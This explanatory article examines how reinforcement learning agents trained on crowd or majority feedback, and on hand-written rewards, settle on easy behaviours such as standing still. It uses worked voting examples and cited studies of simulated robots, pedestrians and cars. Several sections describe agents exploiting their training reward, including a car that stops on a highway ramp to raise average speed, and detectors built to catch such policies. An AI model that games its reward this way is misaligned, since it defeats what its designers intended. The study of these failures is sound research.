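# Crowd and majority feedback as a reward signal, and the easy behaviours that agents learn from it

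## Rewards, judges and easy behaviours

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, for what happened. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Usually a formula calculates the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one, so designers can have people supply the reward by judging what the agent does. Judgements from many people are called crowd feedback, and they are often combined by majority vote.

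An agent that learns from majority feedback may settle on an easy behaviour that its judges tolerate. The usual example is a simulated robot that stands still instead of walking. Researchers have often seen this with hand-written rewards. The evidence that majority feedback has the same effect is less direct, and assessing it requires a fairly precise understanding of how judgements affect the agent's movements.

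### A robot that should walk

A simulated robot might have a torso, two legs and a motor at each joint. Many times a second, the simulator outputs the angles and speeds of the joints, and the agent's policy converts them into a force for each motor. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. It is normally a neural network, so the robot's behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An episode is one attempt, from the starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out.

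Every time step brings a reward, and what counts is the total. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return as the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent would never learn to accept a wobble now in order to take a stride later.

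The walker has two rewards, and most of the confusion about lazy robots comes from mixing them up. The training reward is the number the algorithm is designed to increase. The intended reward would measure what the designers or judges want, which for the walker is roughly how far it gets on its feet. In experiments, researchers often have a formula for the intended reward, which they hide from the agent and use only to score the result.

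### Where small improvements stop

Most work on simulated walkers uses policy gradient methods, which improve the policy by small changes. The algorithm runs the current policy with some randomness in the actions, estimates which small change to the parameters would raise the expected return, makes that change and repeats. For many common kinds of policy, this provably converges, but only to a local optimum. The kind of local optimum that matters for the walker is a policy that every small change makes worse under the training reward, although a better policy exists further away.

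*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand, with two places, left and right. The agent is penalised 1 for each step it stays on the left, 2 for crossing in either direction, and nothing for staying on the right. The policy has a single parameter, the chance of choosing "go right", which is the same in both places. The discount factor is 0.8.

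An agent that starts on the left and always chooses left receives penalties of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which total 5. If it always chooses right instead, it receives a single penalty of 2, so always choosing right is better. But if the left-going agent tries right once and then returns to choosing left, its total penalty is 6.8: 2 for crossing, 1.6 for coming back (2, discounted) and 3.2 for staying on the left from then on. A tiny change to the policy produces almost only single tries like this, because two tries close together are rarer by a further tiny factor. The estimated improvement therefore points back towards always choosing left. With the example's mix of starting places, if a policy's initial chance of choosing right is below about 0.32, that chance falls to zero.

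A standing robot has much the same problem. If it lifts one foot and then moves as it did when standing, it stumbles. Walking improves the reward only once a whole sequence of movements has changed together.

Policy gradient methods avoid this trap and reach the best policy if the policy can be any rule at all and episodes begin from varied enough situations, as DeWeese and Qu note. Their toy agent fails because it has to behave the same way in both places. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the starting point alone can cause a similar failure. In a chain of states where the agent always begins at the left end, never moving right is a local optimum. Simulated walkers tend to start every episode upright in nearly the same pose, so the theorem gives little assurance that they will learn the best policy.

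This happens with simulated robots too. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022) describes training the ant, a four-legged simulated robot, on a slope with an algorithm that adjusted both its body and its policy. In seven of eight runs, the ant ended up balancing in place and earned very little reward. According to the paper, the policy could not get many of the early bodies to move forward, so standing was the safer option. The design process then drifted towards large bodies that balance using little energy, which made walking even harder. Halving the reward for staying upright during training prevented the problem in all eight runs.

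### From judgements to a training reward

People can provide the reward instead of a formula, but scoring every moment of a robot's behaviour would take them too long, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. Its output then serves as the training reward at every step, without anyone watching.

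The current policy controls the robot, and software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long. A judge says which clip in each pair is better. This answer is called a preference comparison. The judge can also call a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or decline to compare, in which case the system drops the pair. The system updates the reward model to fit all the answers so far, trains the policy on the model's predictions, and collects new clips from the changed policy. In other systems, the judge gives scores or simple approval instead, and the rest of the process is the same.

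Fitting needs a rule that connects predicted rewards with answers, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning pairwise contests into scores. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the sums R(A) and R(B). Then

P(judge prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose clip A shows the robot taking a short step and clip B shows it standing. Over three time steps, the reward model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for A, a sum of 1.2, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0 for B, a sum of 0.2. The exponentials of these sums are 3.32 and 1.22, so the formula gives a probability of 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 0.73, that the judge prefers A. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks the step and 1.31 if the judge picks standing, in which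 case training moves the two sums closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, with a gap in points corresponding to a chance of winning.

The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' total predicted rewards. Adding 5 to every prediction in both clips leaves the probability at 0.73, so comparisons alone can't show whether standing is good or only less bad than falling over. Christiano and colleagues shift the predictions to an average of zero before training the policy on them.

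### What to do with many judges

Most work that draws on several people has one judge answer each question and pools everyone's answers, in effect treating the pool as the output of one slightly erratic person. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) calls the result a rather opaque form of preference aggregation, which is fair, but the underlying rule is an old one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model, given unlimited data from evenly sampled pairs, ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers the option to the alternatives. This ranking ignores how much each judge cares. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about grants for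 low-income students, so training removes that information, which harms the students who needed the grants far more than it benefits the majority.

Alternatively, several judges can answer the same question, and the system keeps only the majority label, discarding the size of the majority. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does this with simulated walkers. Everyone in the crowd labels every pair of clips, and the reward model receives one label per pair. If 6 judges in 10 prefer the stepping clip, a reward model fitted to the pooled answers should settle on a probability of 0.6, which means a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, between the two clips' summed rewards. If 9 in 10 prefer it, the gap should be 2.2. With majority labels, both cases are recorded as "step", and the training loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, so the gap widens until some limit built into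 the training stops it.

Real networks follow this arithmetic only loosely. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared chatbot reward models trained on majority labels, the standard practice, with models trained on every individual label. On one dataset, for response pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the majority-label model gave the favoured response an average probability of 0.79, and the model trained on all labels gave it 0.67, as expected. But both kinds of model were about as decisive on pairs that split the annotators as on pairs that didn't, so keeping all the labels did not make the disagreement show up in the reward. Splits made up 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of them involved matters like length, complexity or an ambiguous request, which are differences of taste rather than mistakes.

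Designers can also skip the reward model and send the judges' verdicts straight to the agent. In *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022), several trainers say whether the action just taken was good or bad, and the software combines their votes into one positive or negative reward, giving more weight to trainers who look reliable. A plain majority vote is one of the baselines. To save effort, the system stores past votes and reuses them when the same action comes up in the same situation. This works in a grid world with simulated trainers, where the paper tested it, but a walking agent almost never returns to exactly the same pose, so it would constantly need new votes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports some success with real people, in controlling a prosthetic arm and in training an agent in an online chat room with many users, though feedback in the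 chat room dwindled.

(Judges can influence an agent without touching its reward at all. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use crowd votes to change the probabilities of the agent's actions directly, while the environment goes on supplying the reward.)

### Easy behaviours

An easy behaviour is one that training finds early and that earns little of the intended reward. A behaviour can have one of these properties without the other. A simple enough robot might learn a decent gait early, but that gait wouldn't count as an easy behaviour because it earns the intended reward. An elaborate exploit may earn none of the intended reward, but it doesn't count either if it takes weeks of training to appear.

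When an agent finds a behaviour matters, because the agent learns from its own experience and what it does at one stage shapes the data it learns from at the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a two-legged simulated robot, confined to a vertical plane and rewarded for forward speed, that learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot fell forward while flailing at random, which earned more reward than standing still, and that it repeated this in training until the behaviour was "burned in". He suggests that it then found a backflip, which earned slightly more reward, and that from there it was easier to learn to scoot along upside down than to get up and run.

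Neither property shows whether an easy behaviour scores badly or very well on the training reward, and the two cases look the same from the outside. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for undergraduates, includes a demonstration. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best route to the goal has a return of 6.38 from the start. Two pits end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. Students change that penalty to a reward of 5 and watch the agent go into the pits.

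Under the new reward, reaching the goal is still worth more than diving into a pit. The nearest pit is four steps away, so diving in is worth only 4.0 from the start. The agent dives because it found the pit before it had explored enough to learn the way to the goal, and more exploration would fix this. Once the pit reward rises above about 7.8, diving becomes the best behaviour, and at 20 it is worth nearly 17 from the start. The fault is then in the reward, and more exploration only makes the agent reach the pit more reliably.

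The ant on the slope is a case of faulty search, even though its designers fixed it by changing the reward. Once the ants got past balancing, all eight runs beat the paper's baselines on the original reward, so walking already scored higher than balancing under that reward. Fixing a behaviour by changing the reward therefore doesn't show that the original reward ranked the behaviours wrongly.

The diagnosis is harder with a crowd. Jueng can compute the best policy because the reward is a known formula, but a crowd's reward comes from a reward model that is still learning from clips of the current policy. A failure of search can therefore cause a failure of the reward. If the walker has already settled into standing, the judges mostly compare clips of standing, and their answers give the reward model almost no information about the value of walking.

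Training on a crowd's reward stops at the easy behaviour, standing, only if the judges' combined verdict ranks standing above any walking the robot could learn, or ranks walking higher but leaves no path of small improvements that leads there.

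## How a majority can choose standing still: a worked example

A crowd can collectively rank standing still above every kind of movement even when each judge wants the robot to move. The judges and numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose that 40% of the judges want a simulated robot to run right, 35% want it to run left and 25% want it to jump. Each judge values the movement they want at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone values standing still at 0.1 because a motionless robot is harmless.

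In a vote between standing and running right, the 40% who want the robot to run right vote for running. Everyone else gets nothing from running right and 0.1 from standing, so they vote for standing, which wins by 60 to 40. For the same reason, standing beats running left by 65 to 35 and jumping by 75 to 25. This makes standing what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that wins all its head-to-head votes. Yet standing has the lowest mean value across the crowd, at 0.10, compared with 0.40 for running right, 0.35 for running left and 0.25 for jumping.

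This happens because a vote doesn't show how much the judge cares. A judge who gains 0.1 from standing cancels out a judge who loses 0.9. The votes would be the same if standing were worth 0.001 to everyone or 0.9 to everyone. At 0.9, though, standing would be an excellent compromise, with more than double the mean value of running right, and the majority would be correct to choose it. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which of these crowds cast them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no learning rule can always rank the options by their mean value, even with unlimited comparisons.

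### Two ways out of the example

The example depends on judges who notice small differences. Someone who wants the robot to jump has little reason to care whether it is standing or running right. The judges who don't want it to run right make up 60% of the total, so if they choose standing over running right less than five times in six, standing gets less than half the votes and running right wins. Careless answers help running right only because judges give them mostly on choices that matter little to them. If every judge answered wrongly a quarter of the time on every question, standing would still win by 55 to 45.

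Noisy answers contain some information about strength of feeling, because people choose a much better clip more reliably than a slightly better one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much value a policy trained on comparisons can lose. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable mean value divided by the mean value the policy delivers, in the worst case that fits the votes. In the robot example the ratio is 4. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the best guarantee any method can offer weakens in proportion to how sharply the judges discriminate between options. The method that achieves this guarantee, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no reward model and trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival. It would still teach this robot to stand still, because it always chooses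 a Condorcet winner if there is one.

The robot could also please everybody in turn. If it spent a third of a clip on each movement, and judges valued a clip by the time it gave to their own wish, every judge would value the clip at 0.33 and prefer it to standing. But clips of a second or two are too short for that. Even if a few such clips appeared, the reward model might still rank them below standing. It adds up the scores for each moment, so the mixed clip gets the average of its three movements' scores. As long as most of the comparisons involve clips of a single behaviour, each of those scores is lower than the score for standing. The reward would then contradict a unanimous crowd. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that covers this kind of failure, in which a reward model that can only compute a weighted sum of features sometimes reverses a preference that all the judges share.

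### Pooling the answers instead

One might blame the majority labels and fit the reward model to everyone's individual answers, which preserves the margins. In this example it makes no difference. Pooling ranks options by their Borda count, or average win rate. Standing gets 60%, 65% and 75% of the votes against the three movements, which average 0.67. When running right meets running left, 40% of the judges vote for right, 35% for left, and the rest don't care. Siththaranjan and colleagues count indifference as half a vote for each side, so running right gets 52.5%. The full results are:

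| Behaviour | Mean value | Head-to-head votes won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.10 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Running right | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Running left | 0.35 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Jumping | 0.25 | 0 | 0.38 |

Pooling leads to the Borda count because fitting ends when no change to any score would reduce the penalty. At that point, the model's predicted average win rate for each behaviour equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the behaviours in the same order as their actual win rates.

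The Borda count replaces each judge's values with ranks. Every judge ranks standing still second out of four, so it earns two thirds of a point from each, whether that judge values it at 0.1 or at 0.9. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Standing still is a bland option, and they also mention the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour such options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

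Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which pooling recovers the order of the mean values. Roughly, the judges' deviations from the mean must be independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The robot example is far from meeting this condition, because the judges agree completely about standing still and split over everything else. In a simulation with a similar structure from the same paper, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to every judge. An option from 0.8 up is worth double its number to half the judges and nothing to the other half. Each option's mean value is therefore its own number, and the best option is 1. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which is highest just below 0.8, at the top of the range where the judges agree.

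The paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a spread, and the other spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. Both were tested on chatbot data in which half the ratings were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In the mean-and-spread version, differences between responses accounted for 0.53 of the variation in scores on the mixed data, against 0.89 and 0.77 on the two halves separately, so the hidden disagreement was detectable. On prompts designed to elicit harm, ranking responses by the bottom of their range reduced how often the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, from 30.5% to 20.3% with one version and from 32.1% to 13.4% with the other.

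With the robot's judges, the method should flag all three movements as contested, which would be a useful warning to a designer. But the cautious ranking that worked for chatbots would make the robot even more likely to stand, because standing is the only behaviour that gives every judge something.

### Where majority labels and pooling part ways

The two ways of combining answers can produce different winners. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red gets 7 votes in total and blue only 6, because everyone ranks red above green. Red therefore wins under pooling, although most people prefer blue. According to An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) in *Differential Voting*, the usual training loss follows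 the majority when it is fitted to a single pair, but behaves like a Borda count when it is fitted to many pairs at once.

If the system takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, as Halpern and colleagues note. This rule ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win and ignores the margins, so it chooses blue. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that pooled fitting also follows pairwise majorities if only one judge labels each comparison. Changing the rule doesn't help the robot, since standing wins under either one.

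Pooling can let fast running win, though somewhat by accident, whereas with majority labels standing wins whatever the mix of clips. Suppose the robot often runs right slowly, and the 40% who want it to run right value a slow run at 0.5. They all prefer a fast run to a slow one and everyone else is indifferent, so a fast run gets 70% of the vote against a slow run. Standing gets only 60% against a slow run. If slow runs make up more than half of the clips, and nearly all the rest show standing, then fast running has a higher Borda count than standing, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues treat this kind of sensitivity as a defect, because a reward shouldn't depend on how many near-copies of a behaviour are in the data.

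It follows that a robot which already stands most of the time gets little help from pooling, because most of its clips show standing.

### A vote with a ceiling

In a second constructed case, all the judges want the robot to walk, but some are stricter than others. They see one behaviour at a time and say whether it is acceptable. The robot receives a reward of 1 if more than half accept the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose 55% accept standing, 45% accept a clumsy first step and 90% accept a decent walk.

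Standing then earns the maximum reward of 1. Walking also earns 1, so the robot has nothing to gain by learning it, and learning it would mean taking clumsy steps that earn 0. Improving those steps doesn't raise the reward at first, since a step that 45% accept and one that 49% accept both earn 0.

If the reward is instead the share of judges who approve, standing gets 0.55, the clumsy step 0.45 and walking 0.90, so walking is now clearly the best behaviour. The first step still gets less than standing, but the difference is 0.10 instead of 1. An algorithm that makes only small changes to the policy can still get stuck there. If the robot has to take five clumsy steps before it walks properly, it loses 0.5 in total under the share of approvals, and two steps of good walking, at 0.35 extra each, more than make up for that (ignoring the discount factor). Under the majority reward, it loses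 5 and never recovers any of it.

Standing earns as much as walking, or nearly as much, only if the crowd is large or the same people vote every time. If the system draws 15 judges at random for each vote, a majority of them will accept standing about 65% of the time, the clumsy step 35% of the time and the walk almost always. Walking then earns 0.35 more than standing on average. With 1,001 judges, a majority accepts standing more than 99.9% of the time, and the advantage almost disappears. Adding judges to make the reward more reliable therefore also removes almost all of the robot's incentive to do better than standing.

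### The case for majorities

The arithmetic that creates the ceiling is also the best argument for majority votes. Condorcet published it in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

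For 15 judges who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right if at least 8 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 15. The result is about 0.79. With 101 such judges it would be about 0.98. The same formula punishes a crowd that is wrong more often than right: if each judge is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 15 is right only about 21% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse.

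This result is attractive because people often make mistakes when they compare clips of robots. Chhan and colleagues gave most of their simulated judges error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found in people, and put them in crowds of 7, 11 or 15. If 15 independent judges each err 30% of the time, their majority errs only 5% of the time. But this takes 15 answers about one pair of clips, and the same effort could have produced one answer about each of 15 pairs.

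The assumption of independence is weak, because judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes when they watch the same clip from the same camera angle. Suppose the angle is good in three quarters of the comparisons and misleading in the rest. Each judge is right 70% of the time when the angle is good and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which is still 60% overall. But the majority of 15 is now right 72.5% of the time, instead of the 79% it would reach if the judges erred independently. No crowd of any size can do better than 75%, because a very large crowd is almost always wrong about the misleading clips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in general, a large group's judgment is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

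Shared errors are especially harmful to a reward. If a way of moving looks better on camera than it is, the judges will overrate it every time, and training will steer the policy towards it. Weighting judges by their estimated reliability, as Chhan and colleagues also do, likewise assumes that their errors are independent. That assumption is even harder to defend when the voters are repeated answers from a single language model, which tend to share the model's mistakes.

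Above all, the theorem requires a correct answer, and the first robot example doesn't have one. Each judge is right about what they themselves want, so adding more judges won't reveal a true direction for the robot to run. Chhan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that more than half the crowd shares one idea of good behaviour, but the largest group in the robot example is only 40%.

### Judges who want the same thing

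The two constructed cases rest on different assumptions. Standing wins the comparisons because the judges have different goals, and it wins under the approval vote because the system discards the margins. Judges hired to evaluate a walking robot will normally have instructions on what it is supposed to do, so a three-way split over direction is hard to imagine among them but easier to imagine in an open online crowd.

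Different goals are also harmless if the robot can satisfy them together, as it can't with running left and running right. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 judges watching a one-legged hopping robot. Of these, 11 wanted forward speed and 4 wanted height. They trained the robot on the average of the two known rewards and collected the judges' answers after 25,000 and 100,000 training steps. At 25,000 steps, clips that scored well on speed tended to score slightly worse on height, and the two groups gave visibly different answers. By 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both at once and the groups no longer disagreed.

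If all the judges share one goal and are right more often than wrong about every pair, standing can't beat a decent walk in a comparison. But approval votes still have a ceiling, judges can still share errors, and the labels still don't record how much better one clip is than another. Suppose standing looks slightly tidier than walking in nine clips out of ten, by 0.02 each time, and in the tenth the walking robot covers ground worth 1. Walking is better by 0.82 in total. The majority labels give a reward model nine wins for standing and one for walking, and if the model makes all the gaps about equal, it scores standing well above walking overall.

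Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that this problem arises even with a single person's preferences. No algorithm that learns only which response is better can always find the best language model, because it can't tell which improvements matter most. Keeping the vote shares helps if judges split more evenly over small differences, but they don't always do so. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements get about the same share of the vote.

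Five people said how much they would pay for the better of two chatbot responses, giving more than 25,000 answers in total. Each answer took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. This shows that people can report the strength of their preferences with some consistency, although some advantage was to be expected because only the first model had learned from amounts of money.

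Even if the crowd agreed on everything, including how much each improvement is worth, the agent would still have to find the better behaviour. The crowd's feedback would then work like a single reward formula, and simulated robots also get stuck standing still when a formula sets their reward.

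## Standing still under a hand-written reward

Most hand-written walking rewards have the same few ingredients. At each time step, the robot earns its forward speed, pays for its effort and, if it hasn't fallen, receives a fixed amount called the survival bonus:

reward = forward speed − effort + survival bonus

An episode usually lasts up to 1,000 steps, but a fall ends it early. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that without this rule, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground would keep incurring penalties for the thrashing, which would lower the estimated value of its good steps.

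Some invented numbers show what the bonus does. A standing robot spends 0.05 per step on effort. A robot that simply topples forward spends nothing and averages a speed of 1.5 for 30 steps before it hits the ground. A slow walk has a speed of 0.5 and costs 0.2 per step. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Behaviour | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing for 1,000 steps | −50 | 950 | 4,950 |
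| Falling forward at once | 45 | 75 | 195 |
| Slow walk for 1,000 steps | 300 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| Slow walk that ends in a fall after 100 steps | 30 | 130 | 530 |

The full slow walk beats standing by 350 in every column, because both collect the bonus 1,000 times. Raising the bonus therefore can't make standing better than this walk. It only increases the reward lost in a fall, and a robot that is learning to walk falls a lot. Suppose the robot can either stand or try a gait that sometimes lasts the whole episode and otherwise fails after 100 steps. With a bonus of 1, the gait earns more than standing on average only if it lasts the whole episode in at least 70% of attempts. With a bonus of 5, that rises to 93%.

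Without a bonus, trying the gait always earns more than standing still, but falling forward at once earns more than a failed walk and takes no skill. Discounting makes falling even more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, falling at once is worth 39 and the full slow walk only 30, because all of the fall's speed comes immediately.

### Too little bonus and too much

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tried three bonuses on a two-legged walker in PyBullet, a physics simulator. They trained it with TD3, an algorithm that learns to predict returns and shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. They left the bonus out when scoring the trained policies so that the comparison would be fair.

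The simulator's default bonus of 1 did much better than the alternatives. With no bonus, the robot had too much trouble discovering a basic gait and ended up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step.

Standing still was probably not the best behaviour even with the bonus of 5. In the default environment, the same paper's trained walkers had an average return of 2,459. Raising the bonus from 1 to 5 adds 4 for every step the robot stays up. The same walking would therefore earn more than the 5,000 for standing still if the robot stayed up for at least about 635 of the 1,000 steps.

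The walker also got stuck standing at the default bonus when Reda and colleagues had the policy set a target angle for each joint instead of a force. A simple controller then supplied the force. One fixed set of angles is enough to hold the robot upright, so standing took almost no learning. They fixed this by starting episodes from a wider range of poses for the first 180,000 steps, then returning to the normal start. Because the reward never changed, this fix is better evidence of a search problem than one that adjusts the bonus.

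### The same bonus under different algorithms

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) used a much cruder algorithm. It nudges all the policy's parameters in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, runs the robot with each version, and moves the parameters towards the one that did better. On a standard set of walking tasks, the algorithm repeatedly produced robots that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues attribute this to the survival bonus, which discourages policies that fall early, even though the search has to pass through such policies to find a gait.

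In these tasks, the simulated humanoid's bonus is 5 per step, so standing for a whole episode earns about 5,000. Earlier papers measured how fast this robot learned by how soon its return reached 2,500 or 5,280. Mania and colleagues don't consider either threshold meaningful for walking, because standing easily passes the first, and a robot that stands all episode and falls forward at the end gets a little more than 5,000.

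They subtracted the bonus during training and added it back for scoring. The best humanoid policies then averaged more than 11,500. Walking was therefore worth over twice as much as standing under the same reward that had led policies to stand still.

Mania and colleagues guess that the bonus was meant for algorithms that choose actions partly at random. The randomness keeps a robot trained this way moving anyway, and the bonus helps it learn not to fall over.

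*Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) reports results that fit this guess. It compares an evolution strategy, which also searches by perturbing parameters, with PPO, a popular policy gradient method that explores through random actions. The four PyBullet robots other than the humanoid received 1 per step for staying upright, plus their speed towards a target, minus penalties for motor power and for joints pushed to their limits. On all four, the evolution strategy got more reward than PPO. But in most runs its robots had found a posture they could hold without moving, while PPO's robots travelled much further, so choosing by reward alone would have meant choosing the wrong algorithm.

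Pagliuca and colleagues then rewrote the reward. Rewarding speed alone was enough for the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, also needed a small penalty for joints at their limits, and the four-legged ant needed a bonus of 0.01, a hundredth of the original, and an equally small penalty for using its motors. The evolved robots now moved well, but those trained with PPO did badly. The hopper and walker never improved, and the half-cheetah and ant improved for a while and then got worse.

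Their explanation is that PPO's random actions keep knocking the robot off balance, so it has to learn to stay up before it can learn to walk. The evolution strategy adds hardly any noise to the actions (a standard deviation of 0.01) and can go straight to walking, but a large bonus can lead it to learn only to stand. TD3 doesn't quite fit this explanation, because its policy isn't random and it also failed without a bonus. However, Reda and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 during training, so the noise may matter more than the type of policy.

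### Wrong reward or failed search?

Standing still may be the best behaviour under the training reward, or the search may have stopped there before finding a better one, as happened with the ant on the slope. To find out which, a researcher can score an example of the intended behaviour under the original training reward, with the same discount factor and time limit. The example can come from any source, such as another algorithm, a different reward or a demonstration. If it scores higher than standing still, the search failed to find the better behaviour.

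If an example of walking earns less than standing still, the reward may be at fault, but a better example might still earn more. With the PyBullet robots, it would be easy to blame the reward wrongly, because PPO's walking earned less than the evolved robots' standing. Reda and colleagues' TD3 policies averaged between 2,300 and 3,422 with the same four robots and the default rewards, while standing can't earn much more than 1,000.

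*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar check to self-driving cars. It compares the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Of nine published reward functions, seven gave the crashing car the higher return. A bigger collision penalty could correct this, but a car that still drives badly might then learn never to move. To avoid that, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also calculate how likely a trip must be to succeed before driving is worth the risk, and the 70% and 93% for the invented walker come from this calculation.

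Simulated pedestrians can learn to stand still when the collision penalty is high from the start. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* by Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), each pedestrian is rewarded for approaching and reaching a goal and for keeping a comfortable speed, and penalised for every time step in which it collides with something. A penalty of about 0.05 worked best for 12 pedestrians crossing a circle, but with 50 pedestrians at a crossing of two corridors and a penalty of 20, most stood still.

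It isn't obvious which diagnosis applies here. Under the weights in the paper's main comparison, standing still is penalised by about 1 per step because the pedestrian isn't moving at a comfortable speed, and one step of contact is penalised as much as 20 steps of standing. A pedestrian that crossed without touching anyone would score far better than one that stood still, but beginners in a crowd of 50 bump into each other constantly, which suggests a failed search. Scoring pedestrians trained under a mild contact penalty with the steep one would begin to settle the question.

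The same paper has a simpler case, in which whether standing is best depends only on the discount factor. Suppose the reward is minus the energy a pedestrian uses, which per kilogram of body weight is 2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second at a speed of v metres per second. The pedestrian has to cover 8 metres in at most 200 steps of a twelfth of a second, or about 17 seconds. Walking at 1.33 metres per second takes 6 seconds and uses 27 joules per kilogram. Standing until time runs out uses 37, so walking is better without discounting. Standing is nevertheless a local optimum, because a pedestrian that moves too slowly to arrive in time uses more energy than one that never sets off.

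With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the two penalties become 19 and 16. Most of the penalty for standing comes late, when discounting has greatly reduced it, so standing is now the best behaviour at any speed the pedestrian might choose.

### When stopping really does pay

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a clearer case of a wrong reward in simulated traffic. The agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The intended reward was mainly for short journeys, but the training reward was for high average speed, which sounds nearly the same. Small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars a little, but larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but the stopped car never got anywhere, so the average journey time also rose.

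Larger networks learned to stop the car and earned more training reward for it. If the car had stopped because training failed to find a better policy, larger networks should have helped, or at least done no harm. Size isn't an infallible test, since a larger network can also be harder to train, but it is hard to explain why training reward rose while intended reward fell unless the written reward favoured stopping.

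Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, here a tiny network with four hidden units. For this version of the traffic task, their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

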